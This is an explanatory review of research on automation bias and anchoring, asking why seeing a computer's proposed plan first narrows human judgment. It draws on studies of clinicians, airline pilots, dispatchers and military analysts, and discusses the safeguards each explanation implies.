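# Why seeing a machine's plan first narrows human judgment: the rival explanations and what each safeguard acts on

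## What does it mean for a machine's plan to narrow human judgment?

Computers now draft many plans that people once made from scratch, though in most workplaces a person still reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since the 1990s how such output changes the thinking a person does next. For example, a hospital ward manager learns on a Friday that two of her nurses will be ill all weekend. Her scheduling program proposes moving two nurses over from the surgical ward, and she can accept, change or discard the proposal. Without the program, she would have worked out a plan herself from the staff list. This is plan-first presentation, because she sees the machine's proposal before forming her own judgment. Under own-judgment-first presentation, she would commit to a judgment or a plan before seeing the proposal.

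Her thinking can narrow in several ways that are easy to confuse. She may consider fewer alternatives. Starting from a blank page, she might have thought of hiring an agency nurse, swapping shifts, or postponing two planned admissions, but with a finished proposal on the screen she may think only about which two surgical nurses to pick. She may also examine less data, for example by never opening the surgical ward's own admissions list. She may give less weight to contrary evidence. An email warning that the surgeons expect a heavy Saturday would have ruled the idea out at the start, but it may look like a small problem once the plan is there. She can also lower her standard for acceptance. She normally insists that anyone on her ward has used its infusion pumps before, but now she settles for two qualified people.

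These four changes can occur separately. A reviewer can read every file and still never think of a second plan, or she can list three alternatives and then approve the machine's plan by a looser standard than she applied to the others. An experimenter who records only whether people accepted the plan cannot tell which of the changes occurred.

### Automation bias and overreliance

The wider tendency to follow automated output instead of checking and reasoning for oneself is usually called automation bias. Aviation researchers described it first. Mosier and colleagues' definition, which later work such as *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, still quotes, covers two kinds of mistake. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the scheduling program does not point out that Sunday night has no senior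 nurse and the manager misses it too. A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the manager moves the two nurses as the program recommends while the warning email is open in another window.

Omission and commission errors do not vary together. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, which centres on a systematic review, reports one aviation study with an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors, and two others in which commission errors were more common. Goddard also distinguishes automation bias from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated process while other tasks take up a person's attention. The ward manager is looking directly at a single plan, so complacency in this sense is not her problem.

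Accepting a machine's plan is overreliance only when the plan is wrong, so researchers have to measure overreliance on wrong plans alone and then weigh it against the gain from right ones. Suppose the manager would staff 80 weekends in 100 well on her own, and the program gets 90 right. If she accepts every proposal, she ends up with 90 good weekends, ten more than on her own, even though accepting all ten bad plans is complete overreliance. If the program gets only 70 right, the same habit leaves her with ten fewer good weekends than on her own. Narrowing matters even when the program improves her results, because a reviewer is there to catch some of the bad plans. Researchers can weigh the gains against the losses only if they know how often the machine is right, and Goddard found that the studies in her review rarely stated it.

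People also make the opposite mistake and reject a proposal that was right, which researchers call underreliance or disuse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, the computer misled people on 1.7% of opportunities, and people passed up good help on 3.9%. A measure that counts only agreement with the machine would not distinguish these mistakes from cases where people were right to agree or refuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that reviews have seldom looked closely at how studies measure the balance between overreliance and underreliance.

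In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with a simulated electronic system. Compared with no decision support, correct advice cut omission errors by 38 to 47%, and incorrect advice raised them by 25 to 33%. Whether such a system helps overall therefore depends largely on how often its advice is wrong.

Accuracy can appear to fall sharply when a machine's advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion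 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Because the product was simulated, the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a working tool performs in a clinic. It also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions, so the drop in accuracy includes any benefit the right suggestions gave.

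None of this explains why people accept wrong plans. Overreliance means accepting a wrong plan, so it cannot explain why the manager moved the nurses. Some definitions also include a cause. Mosier and colleagues describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant search. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, perhaps transferring responsibility to the machine. A mental shortcut, an early end to the search and a shift of responsibility are different causes, and each would need a different remedy. It is safer to use both terms only for the outcome.

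### Five explanations

The literature offers at least five accounts of what happens between the appearance of the plan and its acceptance.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or proposal on a later judgment, even when the starting point carries no information. On this account, the manager does think the problem through, but she starts from the program's plan and adjusts too little.

In truncated search, the proposal changes what she gathers. She stops looking for data or other plans earlier than she would have without it, so she has less to base her decision on.

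A third account is that people satisfice, which means they stop searching at the first plan whose apparent quality meets their acceptance threshold instead of looking for the best one. A machine's plan arrives complete, so if it looks good enough, a person accepts it before considering any alternatives.

Felt responsibility is how much a person sees the decision and its outcome as her own. If the program made the plan, the manager may feel that the decision belongs partly to the program, or to whoever bought it, and so examine the plan less closely.

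The last account is that she accepts the plan to save herself the time and mental effort it takes to check whether any proposal is right. This is sensible in some cases but not in others.

These accounts can all be true at once, and they often predict the same observable behaviour. If a manager clicks "accept" after thirty seconds, she may have stopped her search early, found the plan good enough, felt that the decision was the program's responsibility, or been tired, and we can't tell which from her click.

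### How often wrong advice prevails

The figures 6 to 11% and 26% are often cited in this field. Both come from one systematic review, published as a journal article, *Automation bias* by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), and at full length in Goddard's thesis. She screened 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Most of these studies found that decision support improved people's performance overall.

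The range of 6 to 11% comes from four studies that reported what Goddard calls negative consultations, in which a clinician had the right answer, consulted the system and changed to a wrong one. Friedman's 1999 study found them in 6% of cases, while in 12% the clinician gained a correct diagnosis, a net gain of 6%. Berner's 2003 study found 21 in 272 cases, or 8%. Both tested general diagnostic programs of the time, such as QMR and Iliad. Westbrook's 2005 study found 7%, although the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon's 2006 study, in which physicians chose their own electronic references, found 11%.

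These are shares of all cases, including those in which the system was right, so they are not rates of overreliance. They can also understate the harm to right answers. Only 29% of the first answers in Westbrook's study were correct, so reversals in 7% of all cases mean that clinicians gave up roughly one right answer in four. However, the studies did not control for second thoughts, and some reversals may have happened without any advice. Researchers can also count a reversal only if the person answered before seeing the advice, so the range covers only people who had already formed a judgment. We can learn little from it about plan-first presentation, in which people like the ward manager see the plan before they have formed a judgment.

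The 26% is closer to her situation. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that compared people working with erroneous computer output and people working without it. In three of them, from 1995, 2003 and 2009, physicians read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. The fourth, from 2006, tested whether nurses could spot errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug-infusion orders. People given the erroneous output got 231 of 427 decisions wrong (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard calculated a risk ratio of 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

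The 26% is a relative increase. The absolute difference is about 12 percentage points, on tasks that people often got wrong anyway. Two of the four studies, taken alone, were compatible with no effect, and catching errors in an order form is quite different from weighing a recommendation. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its exact size is much less certain.

Goddard calculated this figure, though some later papers, such as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), credit it to *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017). In their own review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, where the output was hard to verify, whereas human-factors researchers had mostly tied it to doing several tasks at once. They also noted that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically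 significant against a control condition.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction in view. The predictions improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct earlier assessment with a wrong one after seeing an inaccurate prediction. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. The two-week gap makes the design closer to plan-first presentation than the designs of the older studies. However, some of the reversals may reflect ordinary variation between two readings of the same image, since nobody repeated the task without the AI.

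Whether a study finds automation bias depends a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, because online workers earn more by finishing fast. That may be right, but experts also know more, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of incentives.

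### Newer evidence

The broadest recent summary is the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the second edition of a review that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, which older reviews hardly discussed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with these tools, and that evidence for it in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They cite work on medical diagnosis, and a study in which a chatbot writing assistant shifted both the opinions people wrote and the opinions they held towards those it suggested. They also cite *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels.

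The chapter discusses causes only briefly. People may overlook signs that the output is wrong, or they may regard the machine as a better judge than themselves, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability (the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone else). The chapter also reports that clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI. This figure is easily confused with Goddard's range, but it measures a loss of skill over time, not the effect of a proposal on the decision at hand.

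Bengio and colleagues give no pooled rate for generative AI to compare with the older figures. Independent researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems, and few studies have followed users over a long period. As of October 2026, it also remains unclear when people and AI together do better than either would alone, according to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear.

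## What did professional planners do when a computer proposed a plan first?

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while rerouting flights around storms, so that there would be a record of how a computer's proposal changed their thinking. The pilots used three versions of a planning program, which differed in how much of the planning the computer did and when.

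### Three versions of one program

En-route planning means changing the route of an aircraft that is already in the air, usually because of weather, traffic or a mechanical fault. The planner has to balance safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort using forecasts that may be wrong. The program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One showed a map of the routes with the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude, turbulence and fuel, and compared up to four routes by arrival time and fuel remaining. The program used optimisation, not AI that learns from data, to work out the altitudes and, in two of the three versions, to search for the shortest route within set limits.

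The ten pilots in the sketching group had to draw their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel. The constraints group could also draw routes, or they could set the most turbulence and rain they would accept and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. Only the automatic group worked under plan-first presentation in the full sense. They had both tools, but as soon as the case began, the screen also showed a suggested route, which the computer had chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain. The experimenter told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

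The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned them to the versions and spent about half of each three-hour session on training. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order. Their performance had no apparent relationship to flying experience or familiarity with computers.

The table gives the main counts, each out of ten pilots. A "class" of route means a general direction, so all routes around the north side of a storm make up one class. A pilot counted as exploring a class in detail only if he put a flight plan on the screen.

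| Case | Behaviour | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored more than one class in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Went north, the better direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Explored more than one class in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored more than one class in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
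| 4 | Went north | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored more than one class in detail | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Case 1: drawing a route leg by leg

The first flight was from Portland to Northbrook. A solid line of thunderstorms with tops at 37,000 feet lay across the route, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. All 30 pilots went around the storm to the north. In each group that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took the one it suggested, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. Six sketchers also worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

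Layton and colleagues explain the difference by what each version made a pilot do. A pilot who draws his own route has to choose every leg in turn. On the way round this storm he came to a navigation point labelled DPR, where he could stay north for another leg or turn south towards the destination. To decide, he zoomed in on the map and saw that the southward leg ran close to the forecast position of the storm. Seeing this while choosing the next leg led him to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of the sketchers said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

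Of the other 20 pilots, 18 never looked closely at the choice at DPR. They saw the finished route on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the airways (the fixed routes between navigation points), and concluded that it looked all right. One pilot in the constraints group asked for a route free of turbulence and rain, noted that the result was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. He said nothing to suggest he had thought about the storm moving.

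The groups had displayed much the same information. Nine sketchers, all ten pilots in the constraints group and nine in the automatic group looked at the weather radar, and the numbers for weather fronts and winds were also similar. The one clear difference was that all ten sketchers displayed the airways, but only five pilots in the automatic group did. So the computer's route had little effect on which weather data the pilots saw, but it removed the occasion on which they would have used those data to question the forecast.

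*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots' decisions, similarly distinguishes reasoning forward from one's surroundings from reasoning backward from a recommendation. In Case 1, the sketchers built a route forward from the aircraft's position, while most of the others started with a complete route and looked for objections to it.

Case 1 is limited evidence. None of the northern routes was bad, so the sketchers were more cautious than the others but not more correct. Two of them also turned off the original route too late, which wasted fuel, whereas the computer picked an efficient turning point. And although Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, they admit that they had not foreseen this in Case 1. They worked out the leg-by-leg account after seeing the data, from what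 the pilots did and said.

### Case 2: when the computer's route was better

On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, a pilot could plausibly go either side of a line of storms. The southern side was tempting because the storm there looked smaller on the radar, but it had headwinds, while the northern side had tailwinds. The southern routes that pilots chose took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel.

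Four of the ten sketchers went south. Three sketchers never opened the wind display, so they did not know about the headwinds. In the groups with computer-generated routes, 19 of 20 pilots went north. They were not better informed about the wind, since only three of the ten in the constraints group looked at it. The optimisation program had allowed for the wind, so a pilot who accepted its route benefited without having to know why the route was good.

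Eight sketchers compared routes on both sides of the storm, twice as many as in the automatic group, but the sketchers made worse choices. Considering more alternatives helps little if a person lacks the fact needed to choose between them. An experimenter who measured narrowing only by the number of alternatives would judge the automatic version a failure in Case 2, even though it succeeded on fuel and time.

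### Case 3: when the computer's route was poor

Layton and colleagues picked the third case because the computer would suggest a poor route. The flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area and tops as high as 43,000 feet. The program did not allow for errors in the forecast. When limited to routes with no turbulence or rain, it suggested an eastern one that passed between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown and merged. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the program suggested a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered clearly better.

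The automatic group saw the eastern route at the start, and four of them chose it. Three pilots in the constraints group and one sketcher chose it too.

The pilots in the automatic group did not simply accept what they saw, though people usually have this result in mind when they say that pilots relied too much on the computer. Nine of the ten put more than one class of route on the screen, more than in either of the other groups. All ten looked at the radar, and they opened the wind display as often as the sketchers did. Some of the gap in exploration may come from how routes were counted, because a pilot in the automatic group began with one finished route on display and probably needed to produce only one more, while a sketcher had to draw both. Even so, most of these pilots looked for an alternative.

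The problem arose later, when pilots compared the routes. One pilot in the automatic group first compared the eastern route with the original on fuel, time and turbulence, before he had looked at any weather. He then drew his own western route, but dropped it because the display predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. He took the eastern route, but afterwards told the experimenters that he would prefer the western one.

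Several pilots in the automatic group rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, without weighing it as a whole against the computer's eastern route. (Psychologists call this strategy of rejecting an option on a single criterion elimination by aspects.) They saw no other plausible route, so they fell back on the computer's. They showed no sign of having considered that the storms beside it might move, and none of them checked what mattered most for that route, which was whether it would still be safe if the forecast was wrong.

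The four ways the ward manager's thinking might narrow help distinguish Case 1 from Case 3. In Case 1, the pilots with a computer-generated route considered fewer alternatives. In Case 3, the automatic group considered at least as many alternatives as the sketchers and looked at about as much data, but gave too little weight to the evidence against the computer's plan. They may also have held that plan to an easier standard than its rival.

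For this reason Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label. They don't deny that pilots accepted a poor plan, but they object that the word suggests blind acceptance, which does not fit people who drew and checked a second route. The label also leaves a designer with nothing to do but urge pilots to rely less. A designer who knows that pilots question a forecast when they have to choose the leg beside the storm can try to build a display that puts that choice in front of them.

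Some planners who sketched their own routes also made poor decisions. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route picked each navigation point by what looked best locally, for example which of two points lay farther from a nearby storm. These choices led him east, and he never went back to compare east with west. He too told the experimenters afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Another sketcher went around the eastern side of the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route. Layton and colleagues reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved, because people who do all the planning themselves also make mistakes.

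### Case 4: little room for an effect

The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, met one isolated storm near Dallas. The southern route was slightly longer, taking three more minutes and about 2% more fuel, but the northern route broke pilots' rule of thumb of passing a thunderstorm on the upwind side. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, and five in each of the other groups also went north. The difference is too small to mean much. There were few sensible routes, so pilots could find the main options without help, and Layton and colleagues think this may be why the version mattered less.

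The pilots also disagreed about what made a good route. A third of them thought it was worth using the extra fuel to keep clear of a storm drifting north-east. No one could say objectively who was right, so in this case we can't tell from a pilot's agreement with the computer whether the pilot's judgment had narrowed.

### How much the experiment can prove

The numbers are weakest for the case that matters most for safety. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. That ratio comes from four pilots who accepted it in the automatic group and one in the sketching group. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. If the version made no difference, chance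 alone would produce a gap at least this unusual in roughly three experiments out of ten. Combining the constraints and automatic groups gives seven pilots out of 20 against one out of ten, which only lowers the p-value to about 0.21.

The effect may still exist, because an experiment with ten pilots per version could easily have missed even a large one. If 10% of sketchers and 40% of pilots with an automatic route would really accept the poor plan, a researcher would need 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The closing remark by Layton and colleagues that a design can "induce 40% of the pilots studied" to choose a poor plan is too strong for another reason. One sketcher in ten chose the same route with no suggestion, so the design cannot be responsible for the full 40%.

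The evidence from Case 1 is much firmer. Layton and colleagues report a p-value below 0.004 for the difference in final routes and below 0.01 for the difference in whether pilots explored more than one class. In Case 2, the p-value for final routes is below 0.044. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that access to computer-generated routes changed what pilots explored and chose, but much weaker evidence that it led them into bad decisions.

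It is also hard to say how much of the change came from seeing the plan *first*. The sketching and automatic versions differed in when a route appeared, but also in whether the computer could produce routes at all, how much work an alternative took, and whether the pilot had to look at the map close up. The constraints and automatic versions make a better comparison for timing, because both groups had the same tools and only the automatic group received a route unasked. The final choices of these two groups hardly differed: nine against nine in Case 1, nine against ten in Case 2, three against four in Case 3, and five against seven in Case 4.

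No group in the experiment had to complete a plan before seeing the computer's, so it did not directly test the reading that timing matters little and that having a finished route to evaluate changes people's thinking, whether or not they asked for it. Pilots in the constraints group could ask for a route after only a glance at the weather, and some did. One had already decided to go north before he asked. In Case 3, the route a pilot in this group received also depended on the limits he set, and looser limits would have given him the good route.

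Another uncertainty is that every pilot saw the cases in the same order. The automatic group had already received two sound suggestions before the poor one in Case 3, and they may have come to trust the program more than they did at the start. The data therefore cannot show whether a poor first suggestion would have influenced them as much.

Think-aloud records show that many sketchers worried about the forecast, but pilots who said nothing about it may have worried too. People do not put every thought into words, and a pilot who has to justify each leg of a drawing may simply talk more. However, the choices in Case 1 fit the records, because the pilots who voiced doubts about the forecast also flew further from the storm.

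### The same test with airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan and revise routes from the ground, together with the crew. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the pilots' experiment with 27 dispatchers, using the same program. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) discussed both the dispatchers and the 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion that comes early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how the person understands the situation and judges the alternatives.

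The "brittleness" in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* is a program's failure in situations its designers did not anticipate. The Test Bed, for example, failed when storms might stray from the forecast. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* warns that this safeguard can fail exactly when it is needed, because a poor recommendation can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

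The dispatchers do this kind of planning for a living, and including a second professional group makes it less likely that the result came from some peculiarity of pilots. But the article's abstract gives a single conclusion for both groups and no counts for either. The 30 pilots also appear to be the same people as in the 1994 article, so only the dispatchers are new evidence. The dispatchers used the same program under the same experimental design, so their results are as limited as the pilots' in what they can show about timing.

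### Military planners and a tool that left options out

A later experiment varied the order directly and found the opposite. In *Weasel* (2005), Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested a program that helps military analysts work out what an enemy might do. The analyst describes the terrain and makes assumptions about the enemy's units and habits. Weasel then lists every arrangement of enemy forces that fits. Analysts often overlook some of these because it is hard to check every combination while keeping all the constraints in mind.

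Eighteen Army and Air Force personnel took part. Hayes and colleagues classed five as experts, with at least six years of military experience, and 13 as intermediates. Each person worked through three scenarios, using a different method for each. In one method, the planner listed enemy options by hand, saw Weasel's list, and then had to choose between the two. In another, the planner also started by hand but could revise the list after seeing Weasel's. In the remaining method, the planner saw Weasel's list first and then made a new one, borrowing from it freely. Hayes and colleagues varied the order of scenarios and methods from person to person. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

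Weasel improved the average quality of the lists (p = 0.018). Nearly all of the improvement came from the intermediates, whose scores with Weasel were no longer clearly different from the experts'. The experts did not improve significantly.

In one scenario, Hayes and colleagues arranged for Weasel's list to omit every option in which the enemy guarded all the corridors through which troops could advance. Average quality did not fall, but some planners repeated the omission. The paper puts their number at three in one place and five in the sentences that follow. Only one person made the same mistake when working by hand.

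Of the five planners who copied the omission, four had made their own list before they saw Weasel's. Hayes and colleagues had expected the reverse. They read the flight-planning research as showing that people copied fewer flawed plans when they had first explored the problem themselves, and they report finding no similar effect.

The results don't show that working by hand first made things worse. Two of the three methods had planners work by hand first, so if the methods were evenly spread, about 12 of the 18 people in this scenario would have done so and about six would have seen Weasel's list first. That makes four out of 12 against one out of six, a difference that chance could easily produce. One of the by-hand-first methods also made planners choose between two whole lists, so anyone who thought Weasel's list better overall had to accept its gap.

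The experiment shows that having made one's own list is not a reliable defence. At least some people who had thought the problem through still replaced a complete answer with an incomplete one, or failed to notice that both lists had the same gap. Expertise was not a reliable defence either. Three of the five participants who copied the omission were experts, although experts made up fewer than a third of all participants. The numbers are far too small to show that experts are more vulnerable, but they do not support the idea that experience protects people.

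Hayes and colleagues suggest that a single risky plan may be more dangerous than an incomplete list of options, which could explain why Weasel did less harm than the Test Bed. The Test Bed proposed one risky route, and a pilot who accepted it was committed to the risk. A planner could use everything on Weasel's incomplete list and still add to it. The two errors also call for different checks. Anyone who looked at the right place on the weather map with the right question in mind could see the danger in the eastern route, but an analyst could study every option on Weasel's list and find nothing wrong.

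## Do people adjust too little from the machine's plan?

In Case 1 of the flight-planning experiment, most pilots who saw the computer's route at the start took it, while most of those who drew their own stayed farther from the storm. One possible reason is anchoring, since the first group may have started from the computer's route and adjusted too little. Psychologists have studied anchoring for half a century, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers.

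Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that received 10 and 45 in a group that received 65. Everyone could see that the number carried no information. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

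People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the product of the same numbers in rising order. A student has time for only the first few multiplications and has to guess upwards from there. The median guess was 2,250 for the falling order, which starts with the large numbers, and 512 for the rising order, both far below the right answer of 40,320.

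Unlike the wheel's number, a machine's plan usually carries real information, so moving towards it can be right. The plan also comes from outside, whereas students produce their half-finished multiplication themselves, and researchers disagree about whether people adjust from values they are given.

### Three accounts of how an anchor works

Suppose the scheduling program proposes 40 extra nursing hours for the weekend. The ward manager believes anything from 50 to 70 hours could be right, and would settle on 60 if she thought it through fully.

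*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) attributes anchoring to effortful adjustment. On this account, the manager moves away from the program's 40 in steps, checking at each step whether the new figure is plausible. She stops at 50 because it is the first figure she can believe. If the program had proposed 90, she would have stopped at 70. The anchor therefore determines which end of the plausible range a person reaches, as *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) explains. If this is right, an expert with a narrow range should be less affected than a novice with a wide one, and people with more time or a stronger wish to be accurate should adjust further into their range. A proposal of 55 would produce no adjustment, since the manager would find it plausible from the start.

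Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed an explanation that doesn't involve adjustment, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To judge whether 40 hours could be right, the manager looks for reasons why it might be, and remembers quiet weekends when the ward coped easily. A proposal of 90 would have reminded her of the winter when half the staff had flu. She then bases her own estimate on whichever memories the proposal brought up. If this is right, more time should help her less, because she may use it to recall more memories of the same kind. A prompt that brings other facts to mind, such as an instruction to consider the opposite, would help her more.

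Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) agree that people stop adjusting early, but argue that this can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each minute of thought halves the distance between the manager's current figure and 60. Starting from the program's figure of 40, she reaches 50 after one minute, 55 after two and 57.5 after three. If she values a minute of her time as much as avoiding four hours of error, the first two minutes are worth spending, since they reduce her error by ten and five hours. The third would reduce it by only two and a half, so she stops at 55. On a busier day, when she values a minute as much as avoiding seven hours of error, she stops at 50. She ends up too close to the program's figure both times, but stopping when she did was not a mistake.

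Extra time should weaken anchoring under both explanations, effortful adjustment and the sensible use of time. But which explanation is right affects whether a designer should want people to spend that time. If the manager stopped at 55 because her remaining minutes were better spent on patients, making her think longer would improve her estimate but leave the ward worse off.

### What the tests of these accounts found

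Evidence that people adjust from a starting value comes mainly from cases where they produced that value themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich reported that people who described their thinking aloud mentioned adjusting only from such values. A machine's plan is given to people, so effortful adjustment may have little to do with the effect of seeing the plan first.

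Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, disagree. They argue that people do adjust from provided anchors, but that researchers have trouble detecting it when people don't know whether to adjust up or down. A manager who sees a proposal of 40 hours may be unsure whether the right figure is higher or lower. If extra effort leads half of all managers to adjust further up and the other half further down, the average barely changes, although each has adjusted more. Simmons and colleagues conclude that provided and self-produced anchors do not differ fundamentally, and that adjustment and selective accessibility complement each other.

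More recent replications have cast doubt on details of both theories. Röseler and colleagues (2024) repeated key studies of provided and self-produced anchors with 657 people. They clearly replicated anchoring itself, but it was no stronger in people who were busy with another mental task, and no weaker in people who had received a warning about it or who enjoy thinking hard. All three results count against the idea that anchoring depends on how much effort people make. Harris and colleagues also reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of the key results for selective accessibility.

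*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested a formal version of the adjustment theory, in which people with less time stay closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 people could not confirm this effect of time. In two of the studies, people answered on a visual scale or chose between two answers so that they could respond faster, and the anchoring effect disappeared. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding this version of the theory, though they still think that some theory of adjustment is the most promising way forward. In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (2026), Yu, Yuan and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and pupil size while they made estimates, and found support for both insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility.

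Research has established well that a starting value pulls estimates towards it, but how it does so remains unsettled. This matters for safeguards because giving reviewers more time relies on the part of the theory that has replicated worst.

### Does more time help people leave an AI's prediction?

The main evidence that time does help people working with AI comes from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. The AI was a logistic regression model, a simple statistical predictor that they had trained on student records published in 2008. Participants practised on 15 students and received the right answers, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on screen from the start.

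Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people could move away from a wrong prediction. They took eight students for whom the AI's prediction was correct and showed participants the opposite prediction. They also varied how long participants had for each student, from 10 to 25 seconds. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, regardless of how long they had.

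The experiment can't show whether people needed time to adjust from the AI's prediction, because nobody in it judged the students without the AI. People who have 25 seconds to read ten facts probably make better predictions than people who have 10, whether or not they see an AI's prediction first. The result would look much the same if people with 10 seconds hadn't finished reading. The judgments were also pass-or-fail, so the experiment could record only whether people agreed with the AI, not how far they adjusted from its prediction.

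Rastogi and colleagues do offer a definition of anchoring that separates it from sensible trust. They start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, and let people give each piece of evidence too much or too little weight:

odds of passing = (odds from the student's facts)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person with α, β and γ all equal to 1 weighs everything correctly. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should.

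β is hard to observe. Suppose the facts about a student favour failing by 5 to 1, the AI predicts a pass, and passing and failing were equally likely beforehand. The AI was right about two times in three on new students, so its prediction should count as odds of about 2 to 1 for a pass, and an unbiased person would predict a fail. Someone with a β of 3 would treat those odds as 8 to 1 and predict a pass. But Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and had chosen practice students for whom this was true. A participant who believed them would give the prediction odds of nearly 6 to 1 and also predict a pass, even with a β of 1, because she had been misinformed rather than anchored.

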